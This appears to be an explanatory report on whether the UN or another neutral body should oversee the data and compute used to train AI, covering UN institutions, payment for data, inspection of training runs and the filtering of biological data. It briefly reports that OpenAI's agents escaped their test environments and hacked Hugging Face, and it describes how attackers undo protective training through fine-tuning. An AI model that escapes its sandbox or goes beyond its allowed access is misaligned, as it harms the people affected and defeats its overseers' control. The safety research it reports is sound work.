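# Should the United Nations or another neutral body oversee the data and computing power used to train AI?

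## What would be overseen, and what the UN does today

Companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models on text, images and computer code produced by people all over the world. The computing power comes from very large groups of specialised chips, most of them in the United States or China. Since 2023, governments, researchers and the companies themselves have argued over whether an international body should oversee the data, the computing power or both, and whether that body should be the United Nations (UN). They disagree partly because people use the word "oversight" for very different activities, and partly because people treat data and computing power as one subject, when an argument that works for one often fails for the other.

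### Training, data and compute

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's output is gibberish. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next word. The software compares the prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of words, the predictions become good, and the model learns grammar, facts, programming and much else in the process. One continuous process of this kind is called a training run.

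Training data are the material from which a model learns. According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN set up in 2025, models learn first from text, images and code made by people. They also learn by interacting with digital or physical surroundings, and some learn in simulations. A body that checked only what companies take from the web would therefore miss whatever a model learns inside a company's own simulator.

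Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A person doing one operation a second would need about three billion billion years to do that many. Only runs of about this size produce frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

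In 2025, the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15%, and all other countries held the remaining 10%, according to figures the Scientific Panel cites. The supply chain is even more concentrated, with a single company holding 80% or more of the world market at several steps: ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in East Asia for making leading-edge chips, and NVIDIA in the United States for designing them. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025, so they also make most of the decisions about what goes into the training data.

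Data and computing power differ in ways that affect what an overseer could do. Chips are physical objects that need buildings, electricity and cooling, and an overseer can count them. A data set is a file that a company can copy, move abroad or delete in an afternoon. Billions of people have written, drawn or recorded something that may be in a training set, while the largest data centres have few owners.

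### Four worries about training data

People who object to the way companies gather training data may mean any of four things, and the remedies do not match.

Many people object that companies train commercial models on the work of novelists, photographers and programmers without asking or paying them. Countries have not settled what the law allows. The Scientific Panel lists legal clarity on copyrighted training data among the conditions for attracting private investment in AI infrastructure.

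Privacy is a separate issue from copyright, since a person may have no copyright in a medical record or a leaked message and still not want a model to learn from it. The Scientific Panel describes the constant collection and reuse of data, which AI's needs encourage, as a formidable challenge to the right to privacy. It adds that companion chatbots gather sensitive personal details during intimate conversations. The chatbots draw out details that were not already on the web to be scraped.

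The third complaint is that companies have too little data about some peoples. Developers build and test models for a small fraction of the more than 7,000 spoken languages, although over 1,000 others already have the social and digital foundations for inclusion. The resulting errors can be dangerous. The Scientific Panel cites machine translation in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* notes that users can also get round a model's protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. Plentiful text is also a problem if a government controls who writes it. A study across 37 countries found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably,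 which the Scientific Panel takes as a sign that state media might shape models through their training data.

Finally, AI models can learn dangerous skills from some content. A model trained on virology papers, or on code for breaking into computers, may pass those skills on to someone who could not have acquired them alone. Studies show that AI lowers the expertise a person needs to develop biological agents, but the Scientific Panel lists the actual extent of the risk among the questions that scientists cannot yet answer. These studies measure what a model can help with, but they do not usually show which documents it learned this from.

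These worries conflict. The novelist and the patient want companies to take less data, whereas speakers of Tigrinya need them to take more, or at least better, data. Somebody must look through the collection, including private messages, to remove dangerous material. A body with a mandate to "oversee training data" would have to choose between these aims quite early, or its members would make the choice instead.

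Compute raises fewer concerns than data, and consent is not one of them. The concerns are who gets to use it and what a very large training run might produce.

### Six functions under one word

Oversight can mean any of six functions. For each function, the table gives an everyday example and describes what it might look like for training data and for compute.

| Function | Everyday example | For training data | For compute |
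|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling knowledge | Weather services exchange their readings | A yearly survey of the languages that large data sets cover | A public estimate of where AI chips are |
| Setting standards | A4 paper fits every office printer | One agreed form for describing a data set | One agreed way to count the FLOP in a training run |
| Monitoring | A meter records a household's electricity use | Companies report what they collect | Data centres report every run above a certain size |
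| Verifying | An official tests a petrol pump to see that a litre is a litre | An auditor compares the reported sources with the data | Inspectors compare the chips and their records with the report |
| Enforcing | A council shuts a restaurant kitchen that fails its hygiene inspection | A fine, or an order to stop using a data set | An order to halt a run, or a stop to chip deliveries |
| Benefit-sharing | A songwriter earns royalties when a radio station plays the song | Money or language tools for the people who supplied the data | Computing time for universities in poorer countries |

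A person who says that the UN should oversee AI may be asking for anything from a yearly report to inspectors in data centres. Public figures also ask for different things, even when they could all be described as supporters of international oversight. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked for common standards and fast reporting of incidents, while Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wanted systems that let states evaluate frontier models and verify what they are told. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wants the UN to concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing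 information about them.

Some of the functions depend on others. An inspector cannot verify a report that nobody had to file, and a report is of little use if each company fills it in using its own definitions. The lack of shared definitions is already a problem. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) found that the bodies that write technical standards for AI have not agreed on what fairness, safety and transparency mean, though these words appear throughout their many standards.

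### The UN as one candidate

A neutral venue is a body or place that no single state, bloc or company controls, and where parties accept common rules or findings. The UN is the obvious candidate because every state can take part, but there are others. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists the G7 group of rich democracies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a series of AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India. There are also engineering standards bodies, a network of national AI safety institutes, and the industry-run Frontier Model Forum. Some of these are not neutral even formally, since the G7 is a bloc and the Forum belongs to the companies that would be overseen.

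The UN's strongest advantage is its universal membership. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. But the Center on International Cooperation points out that the more countries a process includes, the harder it becomes to agree on anything beyond the minimum they will all accept.

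A venue outside the UN already works, at least for pooling knowledge. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each named a representative to its advisory panel. The report's chair, Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel.

### What exists in December 2026

The UN's present arrangements date from October 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body. Its final report, in September 2024, argued that AI needs global governance partly because its raw materials, from minerals to training data, come from around the world. The report called for a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a network and a fund to build skills and resources in poorer countries, a global framework for AI data, and a small AI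 office in the UN Secretariat. It raised the idea of an international AI agency only as a question.

In the same month, all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. They decided in the Compact to create the panel and the dialogue, and asked for a working group on data governance. Neither the Compact nor the Advisory Body's report created an inspectorate.

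On 26 August 2025, states in the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which sets out how the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The current co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

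The Panel synthesises and analyses existing research. It publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", along with shorter thematic briefs. The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, and the first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. The briefs have been more topical. One from September 2026 described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked the platform Hugging Face. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also recounts the episode. The Panel could describe it afterwards, but nothing in the resolution would have let the Panel demand OpenAI's records.

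Two other limits get less attention. The resolution confines both the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, so a cluster on which a defence ministry trains its models lies outside their remit, however large it is. And the resolution provides no new budget: the UN Secretariat supports the two bodies "within existing resources and mandates", with voluntary contributions on top. Experts can write a report on those terms. A corps of inspectors would need a good deal more. (Commentators also dispute how independent the Panel is from governments and companies.)

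The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups attend, the Panel presents its report, and two co-chairs write a summary. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers.

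The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which they saw views converging: AI holds promise if governments weigh it against its risks; countries remain divided in computing power, data and skills; human rights, and children above all, need protection throughout; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. These points mention data and computing power as things many countries lack, and none of them covers inspection. The co-chairs reported continuing disagreement about what kind of institution should govern AI.

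The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. It has a harder task than the first, because its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas", which feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation (2026), in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, puts that review in September 2027. At the review, the General Assembly may also reconsider the terms of both bodies. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure their creation, told Stokel-Walker that the review is the only scheduled chance to give them "more teeth", and that it could fall in 2027 or 2028.

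Developers hold most of the information. The Scientific Panel reports that they set the risk thresholds for their own models with no external verification, and that government experts mainly see the test results companies choose to share. Most UN member states depend on systems they can neither inspect nor audit. The European Union has binding AI rules, including a duty to report serious incidents, but these cover systems on its own market. When the Security Council met in September 2026, verification was still a proposal, and the United States warned against any drift toward global governance. As of December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect the data and compute that companies worldwide use to train their models.

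## The fairness case for a UN role in training data

People who want the UN to have a role in training data usually argue from fairness. The data come from people in every country, while most of the money goes to a few companies. They argue that the people who supplied the data have no say in the rules governments and companies make, and that only a body every state can join would give them one. Even if the trade in data is unfair, it does not follow that the UN could make it fairer.

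### Who supplies the data and who gains

Some training data depends on people who are paid to collect, clean, classify and label it for AI companies. In a brief for UN negotiators, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network whose members include governments, companies, international organisations and civil society groups, says these workers live disproportionately in poorer countries and work from task to task for low and irregular pay. Those who moderate content spend their days looking at distressing material. Most contributors, however, never set out to produce training data. They posted a recipe or argued about football online, for example, and years later a company's software copied the page.

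Contributions are very uneven, though. Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of contributions to the development of machine learning and large language models, according to *Data Governance for Development* (2026), a submission from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). If companies paid for data by volume, most of the money would probably go to people who write in English, many of them in rich countries. Speakers of Tigrinya, who complain that models have learned too little of their language, would get almost nothing. A scheme that was fair to them would have to offer something that doesn't depend on volume, such as money for new data sets and control over how others use those data sets.

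The claim that few people gain is easier to support. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data points out that only a small group has the technical means and market position to train large models, and that it often takes data without adequate consent, disclosure or payment. The complaint extends beyond American companies. At consultations that ODET held in Bangalore and Pretoria, participants cited AI4Bharat, an Indian language-technology project, which in their view benefited greatly from public language data and gave nothing comparable back.

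Still, people can benefit from their data without being paid for it. A farmer whose recordings helped build a translation app gets something in return if the app works for her. When a UN working group asked its members and observers in 2025 about the benefits of data, the 23 replies covered social, cultural and environmental gains as well as economic ones, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. The summary of those replies also included a call for more research on who gains from data-driven innovation. Without that research, it is hard to put a figure on what companies owe.

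### Why a universal body

The best-known evidence that many countries are absent from international AI governance is a count by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. It found that 118 countries, or 61% of the UN's members, belonged to none of the seven initiatives it examined. The count leaves out the UN's own work, such as the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, so it measures absence from groups in which rich countries predominate. A country absent from all seven can still pass its own law on what data companies may collect.

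However, a small country's law has little reach beyond its borders. If a government requires payment for recordings of a language also spoken in a neighbouring country, a developer can buy recordings there instead, or train the model in a country that does not check how the data was obtained. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data warns that training may move to wherever data protection is weakest. The Advisory Body concludes that only global collective action can start a "race to the top", in which governments compete to protect rights, make data available and secure fair payment.

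This seems a better reason for a universal body than the number of states without a seat, because it shows what those states could use a seat for. States that share a source of data could stop a buyer from playing them off against each other. But this would be hard to achieve, since one large country that stays out can undermine the arrangement.

The argument does not apply to compute. A villager in Malawi whose voice is in a training set has contributed to the model, but few people outside the chip industry and its suppliers have contributed to a data centre. Claims to a share of compute rest on need. The Advisory Body noted in 2024 that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. The body considered it unrealistic to promise poorer countries a resource that even the richest companies struggle to get. Instead, it proposed a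 fund to help countries that cannot otherwise obtain computing time, data or training.

### The proposed global AI data framework

The Advisory Body recommended a global AI data framework. One of its three parts is a set of shared definitions and principles for training data, including principles that promote cultural and linguistic diversity. Another is common standards for provenance, the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. Regulators in Brazil and Japan could then read the same company's records in the same way.

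The remaining part covers arrangements for holding and exchanging data. A data trust looks after a group's data and negotiates with those who want to use them. A thousand fishing villages could give their catch records to a trust, which might let a university use them for free, charge a software company, and refuse an insurer. The Advisory Body also wanted well-governed global marketplaces where developers could obtain anonymised data for training. Its model agreements would save a small ministry from drafting a contract from scratch when a large company asks for data.

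The Advisory Body suggested that an agency such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law start the process, since that commission already writes legal templates for cross-border trade. The capacity network and fund it also proposed would help develop the templates and store and analyse the data. The Advisory Body mentioned two more UN bodies with data on their agendas, the Statistical Commission and the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD).

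The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the UN agency where states discuss content, copyright and the protection of indigenous knowledge and cultural expression. It is an obvious venue for the novelist's complaint, although countries' copyright rules on training differ. Copyright is less clearly useful for the other complaints, because it usually protects a work with an identifiable author. A language has no such author, and in many cases neither does a healing practice that a community has passed down for generations.

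One large limit, which the Advisory Body acknowledged, is that the framework "would not create new data-related rights". A person with no claim under national law would therefore have none under the framework. Its aims include fair payment to the people behind the data, but the recommendation contains no levy, rate or right to demand payment. Of the six functions of oversight, the proposal mostly covers standard-setting, with some benefit-sharing for groups that manage to organise a trust. It includes no check on whether a company's provenance records are true.

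### The working group on data governance

In the Global Digital Compact, member states asked the CSTD to set up a working group to discuss data governance "at all levels as relevant for development", instead of adopting the framework. The group has 27 state members and 27 others: eight from business, eight from civil society, seven from universities and four from the technical community. Digital Watch lists seven African states among the members, the largest number from any region. The members also include Canada, Germany, Japan and the United States, four of the seven countries that belong to every initiative in the Advisory Body's sample. The other 166 UN member states may attend and contribute as observers.

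So even at the UN, most states do not have a full seat in this group. But the balance is very different from that of a G7 meeting, and the non-state half includes some people whom no foreign ministry would have sent.

The group divided its work into four tracks: principles of data governance, interoperability between data systems, sharing the benefits of data, and safe flows of data, including across borders. Interoperability means that one system can use another's data without anyone retyping or reformatting it. A state and a non-state member lead each track. Brazil and Nick Ashton-Hart of the consultancy APCO, who sits with the business members, lead the track on benefit-sharing.

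Before the group first met, the CSTD's bureau drafted terms of reference, CSTD (2025), that committed the group to a report with "detailed proposals for interoperability and equitable benefit-sharing mechanisms". Members chose to start from scratch. The terms they approved in July 2025 refer back to the Compact, under which the group's recommendations "may include" considerations of sharing the benefits of data, so the group can finish its work without proposing any benefit-sharing mechanism.

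At the first meeting, in May 2025, the United States stressed that governments should manage data at the national level, in keeping with state sovereignty, according to the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance's *Chair's Summary* (2025). It saw the group's main purpose as sharing information and building capacity, and it opposed universal principles or frameworks. It also rejected any reaffirmation of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil, Ecuador, Austria and others wanted to keep the Compact's language on those goals and on equity and inclusion, so the disagreement was not simply between rich and poor countries.

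The most important dispute may have been about procedure. Many members wanted the report to record disagreements wherever consensus failed. The United States maintained that the group must adopt every published text by consensus, including summaries of dissent, which would have let any single member block the record of a disagreement. Under the approved terms, the group works by consensus, but where it cannot agree, the chair adds a note that describes the opposing views without calling either one the majority.

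Civil society members asked for much more than the Compact promises. Anita Gurumurthy, who directs the advocacy group IT for Change and belongs to the working group, made the most far-reaching proposal. Privacy law gives each person some control over personal data, but most of the value appears only once a company combines the data of millions. Gurumurthy (2026) argues in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary* that consent forms leave that value with whoever collected the data. She wants societies and communities to hold rights in data alongside individuals, including a right to opt out of data sets. In a shorter version of the submission, she adds rights to participation, representation and a share of the benefits. She would also narrow the trade secret protection that companies claim for their data sets.

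The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data made more practical requests. It wants records of where training data came from and how it was licensed, minimum standards for the people who label it, and payment arrangements that reach individual creators and source communities as well as large rightsholders. It also wants communities and states to be able to challenge how data is used and seek a remedy, possibly across borders.

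Other members see less need for collective rights. In Gurumurthy's summary of their submissions, Canada and Finland treat individual rights and control as the central safeguard, and the International Chamber of Commerce expects data to circulate freely once national privacy rules are aligned. This view has some merit, because an individual right has an obvious owner who can go to court, while a collective right requires somebody to decide first who belongs to the community and who may sign on its behalf.

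Both sides of the argument appeal to sovereignty. The United States invokes it to keep the UN from writing principles. Gurumurthy wants poorer countries to have sovereignty over their data so that they can set conditions on companies, and she rejects a single global approach to interoperability as neither practical nor desirable. The strongest supporters of the fairness case therefore want international backing for countries and communities that refuse companies access to their data or set a price for it, rather than a single set of global rules on data.

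The group's report is due by the General Assembly's 81st session, which lasts until September 2027. The bureau's draft had allowed for at most five meetings, ending in April 2026. Members first had a full draft of the report at their sixth meeting in June 2026, according to *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026), a notice from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. They were still preparing the report when they met at WIPO in September, and the UN's *Session Program* (2026) lists an eighth meeting for 4 and 5 November. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data quotes a sentence from the June draft which says, in effect, that AI systems depend on the quality, provenance and transparency of data, and that governments should therefore coordinate their work on AI and data. Few people would object to that, but it does not settle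 who should be paid. The Partnership wrote its brief to get training data, labelling work and compensation into the group's results.

A vote in November 2026 suggests how the full membership might receive anything stronger. A General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft endorses the UN as a place for states to discuss civilian AI. If only 41% of member states supported a text about discussion, a text about payment will be hard to pass. The excluded countries can speak at the UN and may sometimes win a vote there, but the companies that would have to pay are mostly in countries that can ignore the result.

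### How a company might pay

Some governments, as well as campaigners, support the call for payment. Leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes Brazil, India and China, included fair payment for data in their 2025 statement on AI. The difficulty is working out who should pay whom, and how much.

Training a language model on one more page changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and no part of the finished model comes from that page alone. ODET calls this an unresolved traceability problem, because after several data sets are combined and transformed, it is difficult to tell how much each contributed to the result. Radio stations can pay songwriters royalties based on a list of the songs played, but there is no such list of the sources behind a chatbot's answers.

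Biologists have met the same problem. A genetic sequence is a string of letters that describes part of an organism's DNA. Once it is in a database, a company on another continent can use it without handling the organism. Companies that use such data may contribute 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue to the Cali Fund under the UN's biodiversity convention. The sum depends on a company's accounts, so nobody has to show which sequence led to which product.

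A company with revenue of $10 billion and profit of $1 billion would owe $10 million whether it was charged 1% of its profit or 0.1% of its revenue. If its profit rose to $3 billion on the same revenue, it would owe $30 million under the profit charge and still $10 million under the revenue charge. If it made a loss, it would owe nothing under the profit charge. A fund for training data would do better to use revenue, because an AI developer can have billions in revenue and spend more than that on chips.

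The sums are small relative to the number of contributors. If a billion people had supplied the data, $10 million would come to one cent each, far less than it would cost to send. Divided among 1,000 languages that current models serve badly, it would be $10,000 per language, which might pay for some recordings. Ten companies of this size would raise $100,000 per language. A formula like this could support public data sets, but it would raise too little to pay individuals meaningfully for what they wrote online.

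Contributions to the Cali Fund are voluntary, so critics can object that companies will pay little or nothing. A company that pays bears a cost its competitors avoid, and its shareholders may reasonably ask why. Supporters can reply that a voluntary fund at least sets a rate and opens a bank account, giving governments a payment system they could later make compulsory. The strength of that reply depends on how likely compulsion is, and negotiators at the World Health Organization (WHO) have been finding compulsion hard to achieve.

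Countries that provide samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses want a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines, and an annex to the WHO's Pandemic Agreement is supposed to guarantee it. In May 2026 the negotiators ran out of time, and health ministers and officials gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival designs, one from the African states and one from the European Union. Both include legally binding contracts, but they differ on how to treat existing sequences, where to hold the data, on what terms to share them, and when a user starts to owe something. Negotiators also disagree on whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms for the WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. In November, states were still aiming to finish by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States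 reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Training data would be harder to negotiate on nearly every point. A government can withhold a virus sample until it has a contract, but it has no such leverage over web pages that companies copied years ago. The pathogen talks also concern a fairly narrow set of products, whereas people use language models for a very wide range of tasks.

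James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on access to knowledge, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that governments should impose fairness obligations when a manufacturer seeks approval for a product and sells it, since manufacturers cannot avoid that step. The negotiators are instead tying the obligations to pathogen samples. Love thinks access to samples gives poor leverage, because manufacturers can often get the same pathogen elsewhere and tracking each use may be technically impractical. He adds that tying fairness to access hinders scientists who need to work together quickly.

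The idea transfers to AI reasonably well. A government could charge a percentage on sales of AI services in its territory without knowing anything about the training data. It would have less leverage over an AI company than over a vaccine maker, because most countries don't require a licence to sell a chatbot. The power to charge also depends on having a large market, so the European Union could collect a substantial sum this way but Malawi could not. A UN agreement might help by setting a common rate and directing part of the proceeds to countries with small markets, but governments with large markets would have to agree to give up that money.

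Data owners can use a simpler method for data that companies have not yet collected. They settle the terms before they hand anything over, so nobody has to trace a recording through a finished model. ODET describes a South African speech recognition data set that African researchers can use for free, while everyone else pays a fee that funds the creation of more local data. This method works only for material that is not already on the open web, such as new voice recordings, hospital records and government archives. Such material may be most of what a developer needs for many African languages.

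### Governments, communities and small developers

Governments hold the seats at the UN, and the people who supplied the data may not trust their own government. According to Gurumurthy, Iran argued in its submission to the working group that societies hold collective rights in the data they generate. A cooperative could use such a right to secure payment for farmers, but a ministry could also use it to decide which foreign researchers may see data about the country's citizens.

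Democracies have difficulties here too. South African law forbids officials from making people justify requests for public information, but participants at the Pretoria consultation told ODET that officials regularly do so. Data scientists could not get basic public data such as urban plans, and officials' decisions depended on who was asking. A government that keeps data from its own researchers may not represent the public well in negotiations with foreign companies. It is sometimes unclear which government should negotiate. Tigrinya speakers, for example, live in both Eritrea and Ethiopia, and a payment to one state might never reach speakers in the other.

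Supporters of a UN role have partly answered this by considering groups smaller than the state. Participants in Pretoria emphasised that many African communities hold knowledge in common, so the community has to consent as well as the individual. Data trusts and cooperatives could negotiate for such groups. The consultations in both cities also produced a proposal for data fiduciaries, neutral intermediaries between those who provide data and those who use them. International rules could require a company to deal with such a body wherever one exists. The rules would still have to specify who can speak for a community, and its members may disagree about that as much as a state's citizens do.

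The remaining objection is that charging for data could entrench the companies that already dominate AI, even though the scheme is meant to spread the gains. Large companies can pay, while a university laboratory or a new company in Nairobi may not be able to. Gurumurthy replies that free data help small developers less than one might think, because the companies with the most computing power and the largest platforms extract the most value from whatever is open to all. She favours access with conditions on what the data are used for and how they are reused.

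The price need not be a barrier. At 0.1% of revenue, a company with $1 million in sales would owe $1,000, and a fund could exempt it. The South African data set is already free for some users but not others. Paperwork is the more serious threat to small developers. A team of four people cannot document the origin and licence of every file the way a department at a large company can. Any provenance standard would need a much lighter version for small developers, or an intermediary to keep their records.

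People who build data sets in poorer countries have another reason to want payment. In Malawi, the makers of a voice system for reporting emergencies had to collect thousands of recordings because the speech data they needed did not exist. People can now call a toll-free number from a basic phone, and locally trained software transcribes the report for district officials. The project has run on grants. Across all the cases ODET examined, the decisive risk lay in moving from a grant-funded trial to permanent operation.

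## The safety case for international inspection of large training runs

Calls for inspectors in data centres come mostly from people who worry about safety, and rarely from those who want payment for training data. Safety advocates fear that a very capable model could escape its developer's control, or help someone build a biological weapon or attack the computers that run a power grid. Their argument depends mainly on what a company or government could produce with enough chips and whether its rivals would know, and little on who supplied the data.

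### The argument step by step

The argument begins with harms that cross borders. If someone designs a virus with a model's help, it will infect people in other countries too, and anyone who steals a model's weights can run them wherever there are suitable chips. A government therefore cannot protect its people by regulating only domestic companies. Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI poses a threat that none of its members "can contain alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

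Two rival governments might both prefer a world in which both are careful to one in which both rush. But each would do worst if it held its companies back while the other secretly carried on, so neither can rely on a promise alone. Companies are in a similar position. According to *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, they admit that their products carry catastrophic risks and say that they are locked in a race. Supporters of inspection conclude that somebody both sides accept has to check what each is doing.

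This reasoning assumes that the rivals want to slow down. A government that thinks the danger is small, or the rewards very large, has no reason to accept inspections, and the United States told the Council that it wanted no new global governance structure. Even if both sides want to slow down, they could inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with some of their missiles. A third party helps when neither side will let the other's engineers into its buildings, or when other countries also want to see the results. The case for inspection is therefore stronger than the case for having the UN do it.

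Most of the argument is about compute. A frontier training run needs so many chips that few organisations can attempt one, and a government can learn about the run before the model exists. A leading training chip of 2023 did roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A developer would need about 29,000 of these chips to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A university with 16 chips would need about 500 years for the same run, so inspectors could exempt it.

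That advantage shrinks over time, because developers keep getting the same ability from less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take an eighth as much in two years and a sixty-fourth in four. An inspectorate with a fixed threshold would gradually miss more of the training runs it was set up to find. If it lowered the threshold, it would have many more sites to inspect.

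Data matter to the safety case because they affect which dangerous skills a model learns. The rivals compete much less over data, since much of the worrying biology is in published papers that both sides can already read. Data would also be harder to check, because an inspector would have to show that a few thousand documents were missing from a collection of billions, on disks that the company controls.

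The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave supporters of oversight a concrete example, but an inspector who measured only the amount of computation used in training would have had no warning.

### Taking dangerous biology out of the training data

Experiments provide good evidence that the choice of training data can make a model safer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models were trained on ordinary text. For others, the researchers first removed material that could help someone make a biological weapon. A simple program flagged documents containing technical terms common in such material, and a small language model then classified the flagged documents as ones to keep or drop. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation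 used in training.

The filtered models did little better than chance on multiple-choice questions about biological threats, but did as well as the unfiltered models on tests of unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models further on text about biological threats, using up to 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material and then received existing kinds of protective training.

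Protective training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, and an attacker can often undo that with little effort. But if the model never learned the material, the attacker has to teach it. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back once an attacker gets around the protections.

O'Brien and colleagues reported an important limit of the method. A filtered model could still use the missing information when they supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering the training data therefore does little to stop a chatbot that can read the web from using that information. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, which might work out some of the missing biology from the ordinary biology that remains. The tests used multiple-choice questions, which measure laboratory skill only roughly. The attack used only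 about 0.05% as much text as the original training, so an attacker with more time and text might do better.

The results may not carry over to models that learn from genetic sequences. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, was trained on DNA and can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. James Black and colleagues, in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025), trained it further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it gained some of the ability the developers had tried to withhold. The sequences were public, so anyone with the right skills could have done the same.

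This is a reason to control the data where laboratories produce and store them. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), published in *Science* by biosecurity researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, proposed Biosecurity Data Levels. These are based on the safety levels that laboratories already use, which require more protection for handling Ebola than for handling baker's yeast. Most biological data would stay open to everyone. The strictest controls would cover the small share of data that could teach a model what makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Legitimate researchers could still work with restricted data, under conditions that become stricter at each level.

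Such a system would work best for data that laboratories have yet to publish, since published sequences cannot be recalled from every computer that holds a copy. It would also need international agreement. The main public sequence databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, exchange their contents daily, so a restriction in one would achieve nothing if the others published the same file. Research funders, journals and database managers would have to agree to the restrictions, but none of this requires inspecting data centres. A developer that wants the dangerous material in its training data is also unlikely to filter it out because others do. The experiment is much stronger evidence for a shared standard among careful developers than for inspecting careless ones.

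### Who is asking for a body, and with what powers

At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

That same week, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of Finland, makes three requests. Companies should have to test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to evaluate them. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise. And UN member states should "explore creating an international institution"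 that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

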